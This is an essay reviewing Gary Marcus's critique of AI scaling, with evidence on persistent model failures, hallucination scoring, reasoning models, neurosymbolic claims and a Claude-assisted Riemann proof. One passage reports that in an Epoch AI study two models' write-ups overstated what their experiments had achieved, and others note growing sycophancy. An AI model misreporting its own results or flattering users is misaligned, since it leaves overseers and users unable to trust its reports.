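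Todd acknowledged that some figures in the table were probably wrong, and he agreed with Marcus that agents (systems that carry out tasks over many steps) did not yet work well. He later said he was unsure the post had been a good idea, and that he and Marcus had smoothed things over a bit on Twitter. Readers disagreed about whether Marcus changes his mind when someone shows him an error. One had found him willing to do so if the person didn't attack him, while another had found him frustrating every time.

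Todd was right on the main point. A free chatbot's failure shows that a widely used product is unreliable, which is worth knowing, but it reveals little about how near AGI is. *The Half-Lives of Generative-AI Evidence* (2026), an audit of 40 publications, describes the general problem. A score for GPT-4o in September 2024 is a dated observation, while "large language models achieve 68%" is a claim about a changing population of models. In one case, the newest model tested was about 287 days old when the paper was published, although the journal had accepted the paper only three days earlier.

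### How the failures stand in late 2026

Owen Queen and a colleague at Stanford recently carried out the first systematic study of how long such failures last, as Губайловский reports in *ИИ-модели больше не выдумывают ссылки, но льстят всё больше* (2026), a Russian news article. They chose 50 widely cited behaviors of language models, described in papers from late 2022 to late 2025, and gave the original prompts to 20 models released between mid-2024 and late 2026. Nearly half of the behaviors had practically vanished from the newer models, after about 16 months on average. For example, models used to miscount the letter *r* in "strawberry" but now almost always get it right. However, about 60% of the faults were still noticeable two years after publication, and three had grown worse, including sycophancy, the tendency to flatter and agree with users.

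This supports about half of what the critics claim. Alexander had advised anyone who disliked an AI's performance to wait a year or two, but most of these behaviors lasted longer than that. However, the list is broader than Marcus's. It includes social stereotypes, such as describing Black women as "resilient", which lasted more than three years. A model could keep such stereotypes no matter how well it reasoned.

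The critics have won most clearly on reasoning. Tier 4 is the hardest part of FrontierMath, Epoch AI's collection of very hard mathematics problems. When Epoch launched the tier in July 2025, the best model solved about 5%. In September 2026 OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 97.6% on a revised version and solved the last problem that no AI had managed, according to QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026). Epoch then declared the tier saturated. Two months later Claude helped to prove the Riemann hypothesis. Mathematics was among the subjects that gained least from scale in the Gopher paper, which Marcus relied on in 2022, so this is a failure he named that has since been fixed. He told one of Alexander's readers in 2025 that his main claim had been about pure scaling, which leaves open what caused the improvement.

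In *The Age of Wonders and Terrors* (2026), the computer scientist Scott Aaronson complains that such replies are a "neverending shell game" in which skeptics say that of course AI can do the latest thing, and promise to reconsider when it does the next. This description fits Marcus's examples, which have changed with every generation of models, better than it fits his general complaints. Marcus and Davis were already writing about trust in 2019, and fabrication and unreliability are still on Marcus's list.

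Queen and his colleague found that the newest models hardly ever cite works that don't exist, once a notorious fault. *Biomedical Reference Generation Remains Unreliable across 26 Large Language Models* (2026) reaches a more negative conclusion, but it also checks whether the details of a reference are accurate, and a model can name a real paper and still get its authors or year wrong. Fabricated references have also appeared in published work, including one article on urinary surgery in which 18 of the 30 references were fabricated.

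Kalai, Nachum and colleagues at OpenAI and Georgia Tech proposed an explanation in *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (2025). Some facts, such as a stranger's birthday, follow no pattern that a model could learn. If a fifth of the birthdays in the training text appear there only once, they argue, a model trained only to predict text should get at least a fifth of birthdays wrong. Further training could teach it to admit ignorance, but the usual tests discourage this by giving one point for a correct answer and nothing for either a wrong answer or "I don't know". A model with even a 10% chance of being right therefore scores higher on average by guessing.

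The remedy they suggest is to announce a confidence threshold *t* and deduct *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each error. If the model's chance of being right is *p*, its expected score from answering is

$$p - (1-p)\,\frac{t}{1-t}$$

which is above zero only when *p* is greater than *t*. With a threshold of 90%, an error costs nine points, and guessing no longer pays unless the model is at least that sure.

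OpenAI's figures from 2025 show how much this matters. On SimpleQA, a test of short factual questions, the older o4-mini answered almost every question and got 75% wrong. GPT-5-thinking-mini declined to answer 52% of the questions and got 26% wrong. Because o4-mini was right on 24% and GPT-5-thinking-mini on 22%, a ranking by correct answers alone would put o4-mini first despite its much higher error rate. The argument weakens Marcus's case insofar as it traces part of the problem to how developers score their models, which they can change. It also supports him, because the same scoring rewards guessing in bigger models.

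Marcus's strongest argument is still about reliability. In *The great Generative AI unraveling* (2026), published on 13 November, he writes that LLMs are unreliable and "remain poor at following instructions". He mentions an argument that things are improving, but thinks they may not improve fast enough to justify the trillions invested. His evidence is mostly commercial, including studies in which companies saw little return on AI and firms such as Klarna that rehired people after boasting of replacing them. This evidence is indirect, because a tool can work well and still cost too much. He also wrote that nobody would be surprised if AI-written code had caused a large outage at Microsoft. The Associated Press reported in *Tech outages are piling up, and AI is raising the stakes...* (2026) that Microsoft said AI was not the cause.

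The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, provides more direct evidence. It gives AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for, and measures how often judges rate the result at least as good as a human professional's. The best agent initially scored 2.5%. Claude Fable 5.2 reached 41.3% in November 2026, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). This was a sixteenfold rise in 13 months, but nearly six in ten projects still fell short. GPT-6 Astra, which had solved nearly all of the hardest tier of FrontierMath, scored only about 21%. Some of these failures may come from missing skills, such as handling unfamiliar file types, rather than carelessness. Either way, a client could not hand over a project and rely on getting professional work back.

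In *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI reported a related fault. It asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that researchers had recently devised and the models had not seen. After thousands of dollars' worth of experiments, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15% of the human method's gain and Claude Fable 5 achieved 2%. Two newer models did better but did not fully solve the task, even though they already knew of the method. Few people could do such original research either, so the shortfall is less troubling than the first two models' write-ups, which overstated what they had achieved. Marcus complained in 2022 about fluent text that readers cannot accept without checking, and here the text described the models' own experiments.

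## Marcus's reply that symbolic tools did the work

Marcus accepts that AI has improved enormously since 2022, but he argues that making LLMs bigger stopped producing worthwhile gains and that progress picked up again because the laboratories added symbolic tools, as his essay had advised. If he is right, the models that fixed the old failures support his argument, because they are no longer the kind of system he criticized. Marcus (2026) wrote on X in May that people had mocked the essay's title but that its substance was "100% correct".

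### The slowdown of late 2024

The slowdown was in pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. In November 2024 the trade publication The Information reported that Orion, OpenAI's planned successor to GPT-4, was better than earlier models, but by far less than GPT-4 had improved on GPT-3. One employee said it might be no better at coding. Companies were running out of good text, and training on text written by older models tended to make the new one resemble them. Ilya Sutskever, a co-founder of OpenAI and one of the most influential believers in scaling, told Reuters the same month that the gains from pretraining had plateaued. He had an interest in saying so, because his new company had far less money than its rivals.

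Marcus responded in *CONFIRMED* that "scaling is running out". He also quoted the venture capitalist Marc Andreessen, who had said that the industry kept adding chips at the same rate without getting improvements in intelligence.

These reports support Marcus better than most of what he cited in 2022. His original remark about diminishing returns was premature, and in *Five ways in which the last 3 months* (February 2025) he acknowledged that one more huge advance had followed the essay. But he could fairly say that no company had since made a comparable advance just by building a bigger model. Later that month OpenAI released Orion as GPT-4.5, and Altman said it would be the company's last model without built-in reasoning.

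The scaling laws implied diminishing returns from the start, so a slowdown doesn't mean they failed. A model could match their predictions exactly and still disappoint the people who paid for it.

*CONFIRMED* also left out o1, the reasoning model OpenAI had released in preview two months earlier. The model was the most obvious reason to doubt that a slowdown in pretraining would slow AI as a whole. Marcus had predicted that July, in *AlphaProof, AlphaGeometry, ChatGPT, and why the future of AI is neurosymbolic* (2024), that generative AI would "soon flame out", but this did not happen.

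### Reinforcement learning and longer reasoning

OpenAI trained o1 with reinforcement learning. In this method, the model attempts a problem many times, and a program or another model scores each attempt. Training then adjusts the network's parameters to make the successful attempts more likely. The model learns to work through intermediate steps and to detect some of its own mistakes. It can then use more computing power on a hard question by reasoning for longer.

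In OpenAI's charts for o1, a hundredfold increase in reinforcement learning raised the score on AIME, a mathematics competition for American high-school students, from about 33% to 66%. A hundredfold increase in the computing power used for each answer raised it from about 20% to 80%. These are diminishing returns too, but the laboratories had started with so little reinforcement learning that they could multiply it many times over before it cost nearly as much as pretraining.

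In *Five ways*, Marcus counts this as a vindication because the laboratories had needed new techniques. That is a good answer to anyone who thought pretraining alone would produce AGI. But reinforcement learning and longer reasoning are also deep learning. They use the same kind of neural network, which still produces its reasoning one token at a time. The need for a new method doesn't show that Marcus was right to recommend symbols in the essay. In his May 2026 post, he describes the essay as an argument about "pure" scaling of LLMs, which is narrower than its warning about "scaling limits in deep learning".

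Marcus sees symbols in the new method. The Chinese company DeepSeek trained its reasoning model R1 partly with rule-based rewards. For example, if a mathematics problem has a known answer, a short program can check whether the model reached it. Marcus called this "Neurosymbolic for the win!"

The checking program is symbolic, but it only checks answers during training. When R1 later answers a question, the network has to do the reasoning itself. An ordinary image classifier also learns from a program that compares its output with the correct label. If training with such a program is enough to make a system neurosymbolic, nearly all deep learning has been neurosymbolic from the start.

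Marcus conceded in the same post that his essay "didn't anticipate how well a system like Deep Research might work". Deep Research is an OpenAI agent that searches the web and writes long reports. He added that its remaining faults were the ones he had warned about, hallucination and bad reasoning, and cited tests in which it mixed up which athletes had played for which teams and when.

### What counts as neurosymbolic

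Marcus has a stronger case when the symbolic part runs while the system is answering. In *How o3 and Grok 4 Accidentally Vindicated Neurosymbolic AI* (July 2025), he points to Code Interpreter, which OpenAI introduced in 2023. The LLM writes a Python program, an ordinary interpreter runs it, and the result goes back to the model. The interpreter multiplies two rare numbers as accurately as two common ones, the guarantee Marcus said neural networks lacked.

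Marcus contrasts this with Hinton's 2018 claim that recent progress had come from absorbing data, "not from people putting programs inside". Hinton had compared hybrids to adding electricity to a gasoline engine instead of building an electric car. Marcus is right that Code Interpreter puts programs inside the system, and that it helps.

Critics reply that Marcus has stretched the word "neurosymbolic" to cover any model that runs code. He relies on a definition by the machine-learning researcher François Chollet, who wrote that combining an LLM with a code interpreter is "obviously" neurosymbolic. Marcus's idea goes back at least to a 2018 paper, in which he described deep learning as one tool among many, a power screwdriver in a world that also needs hammers and pliers.

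The trouble is that he sometimes goes much further than Chollet's definition. In the July 2025 post he doubts that even GPT-4 was a pure LLM, because he suspects that its safety guardrails included symbolic filters. On that standard, a list of banned words would turn a chatbot into a hybrid. LaMDA, which could call a calculator, would qualify too, though Marcus presented it in 2022 as evidence of what scaling could not do. Belle and Marcus, in *The Future Is Neuro-Symbolic*, acknowledge that people build such systems in many different ways, and the differences are large:

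| System | What the symbolic part does | When it runs |
|---|---|---|
| AlphaGeometry | Derives the steps of a geometry proof | Throughout |
| DeepSeek R1 | Marks some of the practice answers | Only in training |
| o3 with Python | Runs programs that the model has written | When the model calls it |
| Claude Code | Manages the session, edits files and runs commands | Throughout |

Google DeepMind's AlphaGeometry comes closest to what the essay described. A symbolic engine deduces everything it can from the diagram. If that doesn't produce a proof, a neural network adds a point or a line, and the engine tries again. The engine writes the proof, so the system could not prove anything without it.

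Some prominent researchers still reject hybrids. According to Scientific American, Richard Sutton, a pioneer of reinforcement learning, said that adding a hand-crafted symbolic element "is probably a mistake", and LeCun considers neurosymbolic methods incompatible with how neural networks learn.

In *Symbols, neural networks, and mathematical intelligence*, the cognitive scientist Andrew Lampinen (2026) accepts that symbolic tools help but thinks their success favors connectionism, the theory that thought arises in networks of simple units. He draws on a chapter that leading connectionists published 40 years earlier. They argued that people are naturally good at spotting patterns and bad at logic, so they write symbols down to break a hard inference into steps simple enough to see at a glance. With practice, people learn to do some of this in their heads, though never perfectly.

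Lampinen cites evidence that people are poor at formal reasoning. In his first published study, volunteers worked through examples from group theory, a branch of algebra, and then did little better than chance on questions about the general rules. Professional mathematicians also publish mistakes. He argues that experts should make fewer errors in a strictly symbolic subject if the mind runs on a built-in symbol system. He concludes that a network using Python is like a person using pencil and paper, and that the intelligence is in the network.

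This is a good argument about the nature of thought, but it doesn't refute Marcus's engineering advice, since both men would give the model an interpreter. They disagree about what should control the system. Marcus wrote in July 2025 that adding a code interpreter to an LLM would probably not be enough for AGI, and that keeping LLMs at the core "may be a mistake". In most of the systems he now claims as vindication, an LLM is still at the core and controls when the tools run.

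### Grok 4 and Claude Code

In his July 2025 post, Marcus relied heavily on results from Grok 4, a model from Musk's company xAI. He called a chart from its launch "one of the most vindicating things I have ever seen". The chart showed scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard questions from many academic subjects. Grok 4 scored about 25% on its own and about 39% with tools. A version called Grok 4 Heavy scored about 44% with tools.

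Tools clearly helped, but they included web search as well as Python, and looking something up is different from reasoning by explicit rules. Epoch AI's *Evaluating Grok 4’s math capabilities* found Grok 4 Heavy highly inclined to search the web. It also reports that the model runs several agents in parallel and compares their answers, which gave it another advantage.

Marcus also called the scores without tools a strong test of pure scaling, which he defined in the same post as adding data and computing power to pretraining. But another chart from the launch suggested that xAI had used about as much computing power for reinforcement learning as for pretraining, so the flattening curve that Marcus saw did not reflect pretraining alone.

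Better evidence comes from the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle about moving a stack of disks between pegs without putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Researchers at Apple found in 2025 that reasoning models solved small versions but failed at around eight disks when they had to write out every move. Models such as o3 did much better when another group later let them write a program instead. This suggests the models had learned the general rule well enough to write it down but could not follow it reliably over many steps. Marcus is right that running the program in an interpreter fixes that weakness.

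In *Even more good news for the future of neurosymbolic AI* (2026), he describes a similar experiment at Tufts University with models that control robots. On a three-block version of the puzzle, a hybrid with a symbolic planner succeeded 95% of the time, against 34% for the best purely neural model. On a four-block version that neither type had been trained on, the hybrid succeeded 78% of the time and the neural models never finished. The hybrid also used far less energy. Marcus notes that the researchers had built the hybrid for this purpose, so the result doesn't show that a general system could do the same.

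Marcus's boldest claim is about Claude Code, Anthropic's program for writing software with Claude. After its source code leaked in 2026, he wrote in *The biggest advance in AI since the LLM* that Claude Code "isn't better because of scaling. It's better because it is neurosymbolic." He pointed to the file print.ts, which has 3,167 lines of code and 486 if-then branches. In a post on X, he counted 53 symbolic tools and 500,000 lines of symbolic code in the whole program.

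These numbers show that Claude Code contains a lot of ordinary software, but they don't measure how much that software improves the results. Some of the code may help Claude find its mistakes, while the rest may only draw the screen or ask the user for permission. Measuring the software's effect would require running a weaker model inside the same program, and then the strong model inside a much simpler program. Marcus cited no such comparison. The day after his post, he wrote that he was impressed by Claude Code "in particular version 4.6", which is a version number of the Claude model. If the model's version matters that much, the symbolic code cannot be the whole explanation.

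### The Mathematical Olympiad

The International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for high-school students, offers a rough comparison between a system built around symbols and systems that worked in ordinary language. In 2024 two DeepMind programs, AlphaProof and an improved AlphaGeometry, together solved four of the six problems and fell one point short of a gold medal. AlphaProof works in Lean, a programming language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. People first had to translate the problems into Lean. A neural network then proposed steps, and Lean rejected the invalid ones.

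A year later, systems from OpenAI and Google DeepMind each solved five of the six problems and reached the gold-medal standard, writing their proofs in ordinary language. The results show that a model could reach gold without Lean checking each step. They don't establish Lampinen's claim that performance improved because DeepMind removed the built-in symbolic structure, since the problems were different and the underlying models had another year of development.

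It is less certain that the 2025 systems used no symbolic tools at all. OpenAI said its model had no tools or internet access. Google DeepMind said its system worked in natural language from start to finish, which rules out proofs in Lean but not running other code. Either company may also have used symbolic checkers in training. Even so, OpenAI's result is awkward for Marcus, because it came only days after he called neurosymbolic AI "the team to beat".

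### The Riemann hypothesis

The Riemann hypothesis, which dates from 1859, states that all the nontrivial zeros of the zeta function lie on a single line. These zeros determine how irregularly the prime numbers are spaced. On 20 November 2026 Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof that he had found with Claude.

By Alpöge's account, he supplied the starting point. He had been combining two ideas in a simplified setting, and he guided Claude to the corresponding situation in the real problem. Mathematicians long ago proved a version of the hypothesis for a different number system, and one of those proofs depends on multiplicity, the number of times a zero counts. Multiplicity has no obvious equivalent for whole numbers. The new argument uses a long chain of theta lifts, operations that turn one highly symmetrical function into another, to imitate multiplicity. Claude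 worked out how long the chain had to be. Alpöge wrote that "Claude far outpaced me near the finish line" and admitted that he has little mastery of some of the mathematics.

He and Claude then wrote the proof in Lean. He released only that version, since the one in ordinary language ran to more than 250,000 pages. Rubinstein (2026), in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis*, describes checking all 175,187 files, about 17 million lines. They compiled without errors, and the theorems rested only on Lean's three standard axioms. A second, independently written checking program also accepted the proof. The Lean community certified it the day after its release.

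Marcus responded on 22 November in *Levent Alpöge has solved the Riemann Hypothesis with help of Claude!* (2026). He called the result "truly, genuinely amazing" but denied that it meant AGI had arrived. He argued that Alpöge's guidance had been essential, and that Alpöge and Claude had relied heavily on Lean and its library Mathlib, which contains over two million lines of formal mathematics and has no equivalent in most fields. He compared the proof to the 1997 victory of IBM's Deep Blue over chess champion Garry Kasparov, which he called a special-purpose use of brute force that led to little else.

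Marcus was right about the guidance. Alpöge chose the approach, and he had prepared for this problem since his student days. But other proofs have needed much less guidance. In October OpenAI released 377 mathematical results, most of them from a single prompt (Torres, 2026, *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean*).

The claim about Lean is harder to judge because Lean can play different roles. It can check a proof that somebody has already found, or help in the search for one by showing at once which step has failed and what remains to be proved. Leonardo de Moura, who created Lean, has demonstrated Claude Code proving a small theorem with this kind of feedback. Developers can also use Lean to train a model, and Science News' *The Proof in the Code traces efforts to digitally verify mathematical truths* reports that Lean's library was used to train AlphaProof. Marcus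 has a much better claim to a hybrid success if Lean steered the search than if it only checked the finished proof, in which case the neural network and Alpöge did all the discovering.

Marcus had raised this question in October. In *Complementary remarks from Gary Marcus and Terence Tao* (2026), he complained that OpenAI had not said whether its model wrote each proof in one go and Lean verified it afterwards, or whether the model went back and forth with Lean. He concluded that the system might be a real step toward AGI or might have no generality at all. Six weeks later he was more confident about the Riemann proof, though the checks of the finished code didn't show how Claude had used Lean either. Claude must have compiled its work many times to produce 17 million lines that pass, so Lean almost certainly helped to repair the details, but that doesn't mean Lean supplied the main ideas.

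An earlier result from Anthropic gives some idea of how the work can be divided between a model and symbolic tools. In August 2026 Claude found a new result about what share of the zeros lie on the line. Claude and a member of staff produced the Lean version after the discovery. During the search, Claude ran about 2,400 commands and wrote hundreds of Python scripts. On Marcus's definition this was neurosymbolic work, though Claude decided which programs to write. On Lampinen's view, Claude used the computer much as a mathematician would.

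The comparison with Deep Blue is the weakest part of Marcus's response. Deep Blue examined enormous numbers of chess positions and could do nothing else, whereas people use Claude for programming, writing and many other tasks. Lampinen points out that general-purpose language models also found the counterexample to the Jacobian conjecture, a long-standing problem in algebra, and that the mathematician Terence Tao thought it highly unlikely that brute force had found it. Marcus also wrote that, so far as he had heard, the Riemann proof had introduced no new techniques or concepts, but Alpöge's announcement two days earlier had described one of the original ideas as "new and shocking".

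McBurnett (2026), in *After the heroes*, hopes the proof will convince people who still think AI is "just autocompleting like a spell check". It should, at least for mathematics. McBurnett also quotes the mathematician Kevin Buzzard, who said that "we don't even know why the theorem is true". Lean guarantees that the proof is correct, but mathematicians still have to work out what it means. They have made a start, with a version of just 76,000 lines by 25 November.

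Marcus has a stronger argument when he says that mathematics is a special case. A computer can check a proof completely, unlike a business plan or a medical diagnosis, so developers can reward a model for correct work and discard the rest. He says he predicted in 2024 that methods based on verification would help mathematics more than other fields, and the much lower scores on freelance projects fit that prediction.
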